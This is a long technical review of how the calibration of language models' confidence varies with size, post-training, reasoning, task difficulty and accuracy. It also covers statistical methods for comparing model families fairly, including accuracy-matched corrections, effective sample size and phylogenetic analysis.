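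The SAT and LSAT differ in subject as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues devised a test called LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model predicts their age at death and estimates the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables provide the correct probability. The models' estimates averaged 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

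Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. Between the hardest and easiest LifeEval questions, accuracy rose by 82.4 points and confidence by only 46.3, or about 0.56 points for each point of accuracy. If the relation is a straight line between those two ends, then

overconfidence = 24.6 − 0.44 × (accuracy − 9.6)

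with all quantities in percentage points. Overconfidence reaches zero at an accuracy of about 66% and is negative above that. The same models would thus look overconfident in a survey with hard questions and underconfident in one with easy questions. A later model that gets more answers right on an unchanged test may also appear to have lost its overconfidence, even if its confidence responds to difficulty no better than before.

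The hard-easy effect has better support across families than most findings in these surveys. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) also reports that stated confidence responds too little to difficulty. In LifeEval, overconfidence increased with difficulty in all 11 models, but by very different amounts. For each additional point of difficulty, it rose by 0.05 points in DeepSeek-R1 and by almost a full point in Claude Haiku 3. The comparison between the other tests was not preregistered, so it deserves somewhat less weight than LifeEval.

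Difficulty doesn't explain all differences in calibration, even between models from the same developer. In the HaluEval test, the model reads a question with an answthat the prompt presents as the model's own, and states how likely the answer is to be right. About half of the answers are deliberately false, so accuracy is 52% for every model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave an average confidence of 60% and had an ECE of 0.08. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 96% and had an ECE of 0.45. The two models were within a few hundredths of each other on LifeEval, so a comparison there would not have predicted this difference.

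Results also depend on the kind of task. Tao and colleagues found that the wording of replies separated right answers from wrong ones better in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in law and history, with an average AUROC more than 10% higher. AUROC measures only this separation, so the finding doesn't conflict with some models' severe overconfidence on LSAT logic questions. *Confidence is Not Universal* reports that the benefits of training models to state their confidence more accurately carried over between reasoning tasks, and between tasks that involve finding or copying information. They didn't carry over from one kind of task to the other, where the training made both calibration and accuracy worse.

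Finally, the format of a question can change calibration results. Kissling and colleagues found that adding wrong answer options reduced calibration error in text-generating models with fewer than a billion parameters. The benefit was smaller in larger models, and in some of them the error increased at first. The error levelled off at 15 to 20 options, far more than the four or five in most multiple-choice tests.

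### Post-training, reasoning and prompts

Tao and colleagues conclude that post-training improves all three of their measures of confidence. Their full results for Qwen3, which include both a base and a post-trained version at six sizes, support this for stated numbers but contradict it for the ECE of token probabilities. The base version had the lower token-probability ECE at all six sizes. At 4 billion parameters, it was 0.324 before post-training and 0.418 after. For stated numbers, the post-trained version was better at all six sizes, scoring 0.370 at 4 billion parameters compared with 0.403 for the base version. Differences in the ECE of the wording were small, and each version was lower at some sizes.

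Read this way, the Qwen3 results agree with what Terranova and colleagues found in five families and with OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4. The two opposite effects of post-training may therefore be fairly general, which would explain why people who use different measures keep reaching different conclusions. Nakkiran and colleagues' results for Mistral suggest that the method of post-training also matters, but none of these surveys separates its results by method.

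Reasoning usually goes with better calibration. In Qwen3, thinking mode reduced the ECE of both stated numbers and token probabilities at all eight sizes tested. Accuracy also rose steeply, although Tao and colleagues present the better calibration as an improvement that doesn't need higher accuracy. In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 59% to 84%, while the ECE of stated numbers fell from 0.320 to 0.073. That is almost exactly the fall one would expect if accuracy had risen and confidence hadn't changed.

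LifeEval provides a fairer comparison because the models' scores on it were similar. Five reasoning models averaged 54.2%, with an average ECE of 0.037, while six ordinary chat models averaged 52.8%, with an average ECE of 0.150. Some of the reasoning models' advantage in ECE may come from memory, since Michael and colleagues found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used figures from the life tables in about 71% of their answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs. On the answers that looked free of memorised figures, its ECE was still 0.037, compared with 0.270 for Claude Haiku 3, though these two models differ in more than their ability to reason. On easy science questions, reasoning models had hardly any advantage, with an average ECE of 0.064 compared with 0.067 for chat models.

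The prompt can affect calibration as much as the model does. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from five families with four styles of prompt. The paper mainly covers training separate, smaller models to predict whether an answer is right, but it also reports the language models' own confidence. On NQ, a set of open questions, all five large models had their lowest token-probability ECE when the prompt included solved examples. For Gemma 2 27B, ECE fell from 0.447 with a bare question to 0.235 with examples.

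Kadavath and colleagues had seen examples help in Anthropic's models, so this finding has now recurred in several families. But in all five models, adding examples to the question made confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Xia and colleagues also found that neither stated confidence nor token probabilities were consistently better calibrated. When the prompt asked for a stated probability, that number had a lower ECE than the token probabilities in three of the five large models and a higher one in the other two. A recommendation of either measure based on one model family could easily have been wrong for the next.

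### The findings side by side

The table compares the main surveys. "Not isolated" means the researchers tested models that differed on that factor but did not separate its effect from the effects of other differences.

| Survey | Larger models | Post-training | Reasoning | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minderer and colleagues (images) | Slightly worse on clean images, better on badly damaged ones | Not tested | Not tested | Reverses the size effect |
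| Tao and colleagues | Better, though less regularly for stated numbers in thinking mode | Token probabilities worse, stated numbers better (Qwen3 only) | Better, along with much higher accuracy | Better discrimination in mathematics and physics than in law and history |
| Michael and colleagues | Not isolated | Not tested | Better on LifeEval, about equal on easy science questions | Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones |
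| Xia and colleagues | Not isolated | Not tested | Step-by-step prompts better than bare questions in four of five large models on NQ | Lower ECE where accuracy is higher |
| *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* | Worse on inference, better on paraphrases | Not tested | Not tested | Reverses the size effect |
| Kissling and colleagues | Better on most measures, worse on one | Not isolated | Not tested | More answer options help small models |
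| **Across families** | **Often better in language models, but changes sign with task and measure** | **Changes sign with the measure of confidence** | **Improvement recurs, but its size varies** | **Hard-easy effect recurs, but its strength varies** |

### Limits of the available models

Researchers can survey only released models, and only in the ways developers allow. Tao and colleagues could not get usable token probabilities from Claude, DeepSeek or OpenAI's reasoning models, so their findings on token probabilities do not cover some of the most widely used systems. They could study post-training in Qwen3 because Alibaba had published the base models. Surveys also lag behind releases. The study by Michael and colleagues appeared in May 2026, but its newest models date from 2025.

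Families contribute very unequal numbers of models. The full results of the 80-model survey have 81 entries, and 33 of them are Qwen models. Of those, 29 come from eight sizes of Qwen3, entered as base models, in thinking mode and as compressed copies. The average effect of a change across entries can therefore have a different sign from its average effect across developers. If a change in prompting lowered ECE by 0.10 in every Qwen model and raised it by 0.02 in every other model, average ECE would fall by about 0.03 across the 81 entries. It would rise by about 0.01 if each of the survey's ten developers counted equally.

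Size, release date and training recipe also tend to change together. Kissling and colleagues found that Gemma 3 was worse calibrated than the original Gemma, with an error of 0.193 at 12 billion parameters against 0.077 at 7 billion. But the Gemma 3 models were instruction-tuned and the original ones were not, so the difference could come from the new generation, the tuning or both. Testing more models of the same two kinds would not resolve this. Comparing base models from both generations would at least remove the difference in tuning.

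Minderer and colleagues could rule out the amount of training data as the main cause of differences between families because they had BiT models with the same architecture but different training data. They also trained additional BiT models to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the length of training. None of the language-model surveys involved pretraining models to separate causes in this way, and outside researchers cannot do so for GPT, Claude or Gemini because the developers keep their training recipes private.

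## Comparing calibration between models of different accuracy

Larger language models often had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in the surveys, but they were usually more accurate too. *BAS* (2026) found the same combination among twelve models and suggested that better models also tend to provide more reliable confidence. Lower ECE alone doesn't show this, because ECE depends on accuracy as well as confidence. An overconfident model can lower its ECE by getting more answers right, even if its confidence doesn't change.

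Testing more families doesn't solve this problem. If accuracy rises with size in every family and confidence stays too high, ECE will fall in every family. A survey of fifty families would then find a consistent trend without showing that larger models' confidence is any better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones.

### The same confidence at different levels of accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, start with the simplest case. A model gives every answer the same confidence q, and a share a of its answers are right. All the answers fall into one bin, with average confidence q and accuracy a, so

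ECE = |a − q|

Suppose two models always give a confidence of 0.9, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%. Their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.10, although they behave identically and neither model's confidence helps anyone find its mistakes. The Brier score has the same problem. Each right answer contributes (1 − q)² and each wrong one q², which gives

Brier = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

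Whenever q is above 0.5, this falls as accuracy rises. The two models score 0.33 and 0.17.

Real models vary their confidence, so Yang and colleagues also consider two models that have the same spread of confidence on their right answers, with average μ₁, and the same spread on their wrong answers, with average μ₀. The models differ only in accuracy. If they are overconfident in every bin, ECE is simply average confidence minus accuracy:

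ECE = aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀ − a = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

With μ₁ = 0.95 and μ₀ = 0.85, for example, ECE is 0.31 at an accuracy of 60% and 0.13 at 80%.

The more accurate model isn't always better calibrated, because its confidence may have risen faster than its accuracy. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) describes an image classifier with 22,000 parameters that was right 42% of the time and had an ECE of 0.013. Its average confidence happened to be 42.5%. A classifier with 1.2 million parameters was right 72% of the time, but its average confidence was 83% and its ECE was 0.110.

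### Small models with nearly constant confidence

Some language models come close to the simple case. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The median confidence was between 80 and 100 for every model on both tests.

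The Gemma 3 results show the consequence most clearly. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its accuracy and its ECE add up to its average confidence. The last column gives this sum:

| Model | Test | Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | School science | 0.255 | 0.687 | 0.942 |
| Gemma 3 4B | School science | 0.726 | 0.224 | 0.950 |
| Gemma 3 12B | School science | 0.892 | 0.068 | 0.960 |
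| Gemma 3 1B | TruthfulQA | 0.237 | 0.675 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 4B | TruthfulQA | 0.412 | 0.541 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 3 12B | TruthfulQA | 0.671 | 0.262 | 0.933 |

On the science questions, accuracy more than tripled while the sum hardly changed. ECE fell because accuracy rose towards a fixed level of confidence. This is also the paper's explanation for the trend across all eleven models. The larger models' confidence scores were not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B had an AUROC of 0.509 on the science questions, barely above chance, and no model exceeded 0.66 on either test.

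The pattern has at least one exception. The Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters was more accurate on the science questions than the one with 1.5 billion (75.0% versus 66.5%), but its ECE was also slightly higher (0.229 versus 0.210). The larger model was probably more confident too.

Platt scaling removed most of the difference in calibration between model sizes. It fits a two-parameter curve that converts a model's stated confidence into a better-calibrated one, here using 200 questions with known answers. On the science questions, the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models had ECEs of 0.497 and 0.023 before the correction, and 0.022 and 0.033 after it. The smallest model was then about as well calibrated as the largest, even though it was right only a third of the time and the largest was right 92% of the time. The original difference was therefore mostly in the models' general level of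 confidence.

### Three ways to compare models at equal accuracy

Yang and colleagues proposed three corrections for differences in accuracy. The corrections disagree on the paper's results for Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, tested on 1,500 trivia questions. The smaller model answered 59.9% of the questions correctly and the larger one 79.1%. With confidence measured by P(True), their ECEs were 0.250 and 0.156, so the larger model looked better calibrated.

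One correction keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so their accuracy on these questions is equal. In the example, 1,119 questions remain, or 74.6%. The two models' overall accuracies imply that both were right on about 57% of all questions and both wrong on about 18%. Most of the discarded questions were ones that only the larger model got right. Dropping them removes many of the smaller model's overconfident mistakes, and its ECE falls to 0.144. The larger model's ECE rises to 0.179, which reverses the ranking.

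Another correction keeps all the answers but changes how much each one counts. If the more accurate model has accuracy a_A and the other has a_B, the answers of the more accurate model get these weights:

- a_B / a_A for each right answer
- (1 − a_B) / (1 − a_A) for each wrong answer

For the larger Llama model, each right answer gets a weight of 0.599 / 0.791 = 0.76 and each wrong answer a weight of 0.401 / 0.209 = 1.92. This makes its weighted accuracy 59.9%, the same as the smaller model's. Its weighted ECE is 0.298, while the smaller model's ECE stays at 0.250, so the ranking reverses again.

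For the remaining correction, the researchers pool both models' answers and ask each model how likely every answer is to be right, so both judge the same candidates. The larger Llama model is again better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.159 against 0.191 for the smaller one. This tests a somewhat different skill, since each model has to judge the other's answers as well as its own, and it may favour its own.

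| Comparison | ECE, 8 billion | ECE, 70 billion | Better calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, uncorrected | 0.250 | 0.156 | Larger |
| Questions with the same outcome | 0.144 | 0.179 | Smaller |
| Reweighted to equal accuracy | 0.250 | 0.298 | Smaller |
| Same candidate answers | 0.191 | 0.159 | Larger |

Two models that always give the same constant confidence would tie under all three corrections, as one would want.

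### How often the rankings reverse

Yang and colleagues compared eight pairs of models. Three pairs differed in size: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. In the other five pairs, the same model used different amounts of reasoning: Qwen3 at three sizes with thinking mode on and off, and GPT-OSS at both sizes with high and low reasoning effort.

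All the models answered questions from five datasets:

- FreshQA, 600 factual questions
- TriviaQA, the 1,500 trivia questions in the example
- GPQA Diamond, 198 expert-level multiple-choice questions
- LiveBench, 200 reasoning problems
- MMLU-Pro, 2,841 questions on computer science, chemistry and physics

The researchers measured confidence by stated numbers, P(True) and agreement between ten repeated answers, which makes 120 combinations of pair, dataset and measure.

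The larger the accuracy gap between two models, the lower the more accurate model's uncorrected ECE tended to be relative to the other's. The correlation was −0.67 across 40 points, one for each model pair on each dataset, but the points are far from independent because they come from only eight pairs.

Correction often reversed the rankings, so that the model with the better uncorrected score no longer had the better score. For pairs that differed in size, the share of reversals ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the correction, the score and the measure of confidence. For pairs that differed in reasoning, the highest share was 65%, which occurred when the models judged the same candidates and confidence came from repeated answers. The ECE ranking stayed the same under all three corrections in only 28.3% of the 120 combinations. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies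 were within 10 percentage points of each other. Above 10 points, they didn't become steadily more common as the difference in accuracy grew.

The 28.3% figure makes uncorrected rankings look less stable than they are. Each combination has three chances to reverse, and some of the differences are so small that chance could change their sign. To check this, Yang and colleagues redrew the questions at random 2,000 times and counted a reversal as firm only if the 95% intervals for the uncorrected and corrected differences lay entirely on opposite sides of zero. Even by this standard, reversals were too common to ignore, with at least one correction firmly reversing the ranking in 31 of the 120 combinations (25.8%) for ECE and in 45 (37.5%) for the Brier score.

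In other cases, correcting for accuracy reduced the larger model's advantage but did not eliminate it. On MMLU-Pro, the ECE of the larger Llama model's stated confidence was 0.29 lower than the smaller model's before correction and 0.17 lower after reweighting. The other two corrections also favoured the larger model.

In the published GPT-OSS size comparison on GPQA Diamond, the 20-billion-parameter model was the less accurate of the two, so reweighting should have left the ECE of its stated confidence at 0.092. The table instead gives 0.343, the figure from the comparison of its high and low reasoning effort. The tables therefore don't compare the two sizes at equal accuracy. If the reversal rates were calculated from the same figures, a third of the size comparisons are unreliable.

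The researchers acknowledge several limits. They tested only open models. Each correction has its own weakness, so they recommend considering all three together, with reweighting as the default. They haven't yet shown that the corrected rankings help with practical decisions, such as when a model should decline to answer. Most of the results treat answers as either right or wrong. In a smaller test that gave partial credit for following instructions and writing code, the larger Qwen2.5 model scored better before correction, but the smaller one scored better under both reweighting and the same-outcome comparison.

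### Problems with matching accuracy

Reweighting can make a perfectly calibrated model look worse than an overconfident one. Suppose that model A always gives a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, while model B always gives 0.8 and is right 60% of the time. Model A has an ECE of zero and model B has an ECE of 0.20. Reweighting model A to an accuracy of 60% raises its ECE to 0.30, which is worse than model B's. Reweighting model B to 90% instead lowers its ECE to 0.10, which is still worse than model A's. The ranking depends on which common accuracy the researcher chooses, and Yang and colleagues always choose the lower of the two models' accuracies.

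This happens because reweighting changes the share of right answers but leaves the model's confidence in each answer unchanged, whereas a well-calibrated model given harder questions would lower its confidence. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example of a closely related problem, in which even the best possible classifier, calibrated when two categories are equally common, needs correcting once one makes up 80% of cases. In the reweighted comparison, the two categories are right and wrong answers. The comparison is a fair test of whether two models differ in the confidence they give to right answers and to wrong ones, but it doesn't settle which model is better calibrated on the questions they actually answered.

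Matching accuracy by choosing harder questions has a different drawback, which Grimbly (2026) found when comparing languages in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*. Across seven models, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better in English than in 16 African languages, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.60. When Grimbly matched accuracy by keeping only the hardest English questions, the difference almost disappeared, because English confidence was also poor on those questions. When Grimbly compared questions of equal difficulty in English, most of the difference remained, but accuracy was no longer equal. Discarding right English answers at random would also match accuracy, but on average it would not change the AUROC difference. The conclusion therefore depends on the method of adjustment. Grimbly recommends reporting the adjusted difference next to the raw one and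 naming the questions used.

Another approach is to measure how well a model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high that confidence is overall. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) divides the information that confidence provides about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. The result is 0 if confidence is uninformative and approaches 1 if it separates right answers from wrong ones completely. A model that always reports the same confidence scores 0, even if its ECE is perfect. Among four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the most accurate had the lowest score on trivia questions, about half the highest.

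An earlier version of Cacioli's paper reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. That finding disappeared after a correction to the automatic grading, which had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mainly when the right answer was inside a longer sentence. The correction raised one model's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. An error of that size would also distort ECE. If an overconfident model always gives a confidence of 0.9, understating its accuracy by 13 points raises its ECE by 0.13. Some apparent differences in calibration between families may therefore come from how wordy their answers are.

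No single corrected score avoids all these problems. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends reporting accuracy, calibration error and a broader score of prediction quality. For comparisons between families, average confidence is also worth reporting, since comparing it with accuracy shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

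### Forecasting past the turning point

Someone who wants to predict the ECE of a future model shouldn't remove the effect of accuracy, because that model's users will face the mistakes it actually makes. But the forecast has to treat accuracy and confidence separately. Suppose that confidence stays at 0.9 while accuracy improves from one generation to the next:

| Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
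|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.40 | 0.40 | 0.410 |
| 0.70 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.170 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.090 |
| 0.98 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.026 |

ECE falls from 0.40 to zero, then rises to 0.08 as the model becomes underconfident. A forecaster who had only the first three rows would see ECE fall in a straight line, by 0.10 for every 10 points of accuracy. Extending that line to an accuracy of 0.98 gives an ECE of −0.08, which is impossible. If the forecaster rounded this up to zero, they would predict perfect calibration, but the model would be about as badly calibrated as one with an accuracy of 0.82. Confidence minus accuracy, in the second column, continues in a straight line through zero, so it is a better measure to extrapolate than ECE.

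The Brier score hides the turning point because it keeps falling past it. For accuracy a and constant confidence q, the score equals a(1 − a) + (a − q)². The first term is the score of a forecaster who knows only the model's accuracy, and it shrinks as accuracy approaches 1. The second term is the penalty for miscalibration. It falls from 0.16 to zero and then rises to 0.0064, but this rise is smaller than the drop in the first term.

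Some recent models are already near the turning point or past it. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most of the models it tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by as much as 29 percentage points. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. If a successor got more portraits right without becoming more confident, its calibration would get worse. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best Brier score in the comparison by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, was underconfident on all four of their question types.

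On the LSAT logic questions used by Michael and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o was overconfident, with 36% accuracy and an average confidence of 86%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was underconfident by 15 points, with 97% accuracy and an average confidence of 82%. Almost all of the change came from accuracy, which was 61 points higher for o3, while average confidence was only 4 points lower.

DeepSeek's models did not follow this pattern. On the same questions, DeepSeek-V3 was right 35% of the time with an average confidence of 64%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 95% of the time with an average confidence of almost 100%. Suppose a forecaster had known how accurate the reasoning models would be but assumed that confidence would stay the same. They would have predicted that o3 would be underconfident by 11 points, fairly close to the actual 15. They would also have predicted that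 DeepSeek-R1 would be underconfident by 32 points, but it was overconfident by 4.

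## Why models from the same family count as few data points

A forecaster who had seen only OpenAI's models would have been wrong about DeepSeek's. Testing a dozen more OpenAI models would not have helped much, because they would all have shared whatever is peculiar to OpenAI's training.

### Splitting a trend into shared and family parts

Suppose a researcher measures the calibration error y of several models in each of several families. A simple model for the result of model i in family j is

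y_ij = α + β·s_ij + a_j + b_j·s_ij + ε_ij

As before, s is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters. The intercept α and the slope β describe the average family. Family j's intercept differs from α by a_j, and its slope differs from β by b_j. The noise ε_ij covers chance variation in training and from the limited number of test questions. Across all families, a_j and b_j average zero. The variance of b_j, written τ², is the between-family variance of the size effect.

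Statisticians call this a linear mixed-effects model. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the general form as effects shared by a whole population plus random deviations for each group. The deviation b_j combines the effects of all recipe differences on the slope, including differences nobody recorded.

With only one family, the equation becomes

y_i = (α + a) + (β + b)·s_i + ε_i

and the data determine only the two sums in brackets. If the measured slope is −0.04, the average family may have a slope of −0.04 and this family may be typical. Or the average slope may be zero and this family may be unusual. Both explanations fit the data equally well, at every size.

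The same point shows up in the precision of the estimate. Let σ² be the variance of the noise and S the sum of the squared distances of the tested sizes from their mean. The slope measured in one family then differs from the overall slope β with variance

τ² + σ²/S

Testing more sizes increases S, and asking more questions reduces σ². Neither changes τ². Averaging the slopes of J families divides the whole expression by J, so only more families can reduce the first term. With invented values of τ = 0.02 and σ = 0.01, and models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters (S = 2), the typical errors are:

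| Models tested | Error in each family's own slope | Error in the overall slope |
|---|---|---|
| One family, three sizes | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| One family, unlimited sizes | 0 | 0.020 |
| Four families, three sizes each | 0.007 | 0.011 |

A researcher with data from one family can't calculate the 0.021, because that requires τ. Standard software would report 0.007, based on the scatter of the points around that family's own line. That figure is correct for the family tested but too small by a factor of three for families in general.

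Much of the statistical advice on evaluating language models concerns error from the choice of questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the questions as a random sample but the models as fixed. That makes sense for deciding which of six particular models is best, but the resulting error bars only describe how results might change with other questions, not with other models.

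### Effective sample size

Similar reasoning applies to an average, such as the mean calibration error of all current models. Survey statisticians have long had a formula for people sampled in clusters, which they usually credit to Leslie Kish. For n models in families of m each, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that lies between families. If ρ is 0, relatives are no more alike than strangers and every model counts fully. If ρ is 1, all the models in a family are identical and each family counts once. With ρ = 0.6, twenty models can be worth very different amounts:

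| Arrangement of 20 models | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 20 families of one | 20 |
| 10 families of two | 12.5 |
| 4 families of five | 5.9 |
| 1 family of twenty | 1.6 |

A family can never count for more than 1/ρ models, however many the developer releases. With an illustrative ρ of 0.6, that limit is 1.67. The limit is above one because a single model differs from the overall average through both its family's peculiarities and its own, and testing its relatives averages out the second. Estimating ρ for calibration requires several families with several models in each, so researchers can't tell from a single-family study how much to discount its sample.

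The formula is for averages and shouldn't be applied mechanically to trends. Using models from the same family makes it easier to measure the effect of size within that family, because anything that shifts them all equally cancels out. But each family still supplies only one value of b_j for estimating the overall slope.

### When the pooled trend has the wrong sign

Ignoring families can do worse than overstate precision. In this invented example, three developers each release three models, and ECE gets worse with size in every family:

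| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 1, 10 | 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 |
| B | 1, 10, 100 | 0.14, 0.15, 0.16 |
| C | 10, 100, 1,000 | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 |

Within each family, ECE rises by 0.01 for every tenfold increase in size. But across all nine models, the correlation between size and ECE is −0.58, and the fitted line falls by 0.025 for every tenfold increase. The pooled line falls because developer C has both the largest models and the best recipe for calibration, so the recipe's effect is mistaken for an effect of size. If developer A builds a model with 100 billion parameters, the pooled line predicts an ECE of 0.125, while the family's own trend predicts 0.23.

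Adding a family intercept to the analysis doesn't always fully solve the problem. The usual mixed-effects model assumes that the intercept a_j is unrelated to size, but in the example the families with large models have low intercepts. The estimated slope can then mix the trend within families with the trend between them. A researcher can separate the two by including each family's average size as its own term. In the example, this gives a slope of +0.01 within families and −0.06 between them.

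Linguists have found the same pattern in real data. Related languages resemble each other because they inherited features from a common ancestor, and neighbouring languages borrow from each other, so languages aren't independent data points. This is known as Galton's problem. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, tests an earlier claim that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. Across 1,182 languages treated as independent, the correlation between the two (both on logarithmic scales) is 0.39, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.44. A hierarchical model estimates a correlation of 0.58 between language families and −0.07 among languages within them, so we shouldn't expect a language that gains speakers to gain sounds. Jäger attributes the correlation between families to some third factor, probably geography combined with historical accident.

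Some pooled findings also hold within families. Jäger tests whether languages that put grammatical markers at the front of words tend to have prepositions, using a sample of 422 languages. Only 21% of strongly suffixing languages have prepositions, compared with 92% of strongly prefixing ones. The hierarchical model shows a clear association between families (0.71), but its within-family estimate is too uncertain to establish one there, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98. A more detailed model gives a within-family correlation of 0.35, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.62, which excludes zero.

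That more detailed model uses a family tree. A single term for each family treats Spanish as equally close to Portuguese and to Greek, while the tree lets the expected similarity of two languages shrink with the distance between them:

Cov(x_i, x_j) = (σ²/2λ) · exp(−λ·t_ij)

Here t_ij is the length of the path through the tree from language i to language j, σ sets the amount of random change and λ sets how quickly inherited similarity fades. Biologists had the general idea decades earlier. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985), Joseph Felsenstein considered 40 species made up of two groups of 20 close relatives. A plot of two traits can show a convincing correlation across all 40, although the only real evidence is a single difference between the two groups. He proposed analysing differences between neighbouring branches of the tree, scaled by the time since they split, because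 each difference reflects separate evolution.

For language models, comparing two sizes from one family is roughly equivalent to Felsenstein's contrasts. A tree would also be a natural way to handle release lines, since Qwen3 is presumably closer to Qwen2.5 than to Llama 3.1, and two sizes of Qwen3 are closer to each other than to Qwen2.5. But developers seldom publish enough information to draw the tree.

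### Recalculating a published interval

In the comparison of raw calibration scores by Yang and colleagues, the correlation of −0.67 between accuracy gaps and ECE gaps came with a 95% interval of −0.81 to −0.45. The standard method for such an interval, Fisher's transformation, reproduces it exactly if all 40 points are independent. The method converts the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

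which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = −0.67, z is −0.811. With n = 40, the standard error is 0.164, so the interval for z runs from −1.133 to −0.489. Converting back gives −0.81 to −0.45.

But the 40 points come from only eight pairs of models. If the pairs are the independent units, n is 8, the standard error rises to 0.447, and the interval becomes −0.93 to 0.07, which includes zero.

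This correction is deliberately severe. It assumes that testing a pair on five datasets gives no more information than testing it on one, and that the correlation would still be −0.67 after averaging over the datasets. If points from the same pair overlapped less, equivalent to a ρ of 0.3, the 40 points would count as about 18 and the interval would be −0.87 to −0.30. But even eight overstates the number of independent points, because the two GPT-OSS models at high reasoning effort each appear in two pairs, and all eight pairs come from four families. With n = 4, the interval would be −0.99 to 0.82.

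The correlation may still be real. There is a separate mathematical reason to expect it, since an overconfident model lowers its ECE by getting more answers right. But without that argument, the 40 points would be weak evidence about a family outside the study. Redrawing the questions 2,000 times, the study's other check, doesn't address this weakness because every redraw uses the same models.

It is possible to redraw the models instead. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, do this for 38 models from 20 providers. They compare all 703 possible pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them. If each pair's value is the sum of a contribution from each model, with variance σ_g², and a remainder specific to the pair, with variance σ_e², the average over all pairs has variance

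4σ_g²/38 + σ_e²/703

The first term shrinks only with the number of models. If the two variances are equal, the 703 pairs carry about as much information as 28 independent pairs. Tieman and Markou therefore repeat the whole analysis 2,000 times, each time drawing 38 models at random with replacement and rebuilding the pairs. In simulations with no real association, their 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero 3% of the time, so the intervals are, if anything, too wide. The method still treats two models from one provider as separate draws, so a study of family differences would have to resample whole families instead.

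### Are different families independent?

Model families may not be independent of one another, though counting families instead of models assumes that they are. Developers train on overlapping collections of web text, and some use distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another. One of the 38 models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, is a Llama model from Meta that was further trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so it derives from two families.

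Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, try to recover such relationships from the models' outputs alone. They borrow a measure from population genetics, treating a fragment of text as a gene and the continuation a model gives it as a variant of that gene. Each model continues 128 fragments 32 times, and only the first four characters of each continuation count, so that models which split words differently remain comparable. If P₁(a|g) and P₂(a|g) are the shares of continuation a after fragment g in two models, their similarity is

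S = Σ P₁(a|g)·P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² · Σ P₂(a|g)²)

with the sums taken over all fragments and continuations. It is 1 for identical shares and 0 if the models never give the same continuation. The distance, −log S, then feeds a standard algorithm for drawing family trees.

The method correctly reconstructed the family tree of five descendants of Mistral 7B whose ancestry was public. Applied to 111 open and 45 closed models, it mostly grouped them by family, with clear clusters for Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom. OPT, Pythia and Falcon models were more mixed together, although they come from different developers. Yax and colleagues point out that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were each trained on a version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The method also placed three early GPT-3 models near this cluster, which suggests similar training text but doesn't prove it.

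Yax and colleagues also used the distances to predict scores on six benchmarks for families left out of the fitting, and the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.68 on average. These were accuracy scores, so the result doesn't show whether models that are close on the tree are also similarly calibrated.

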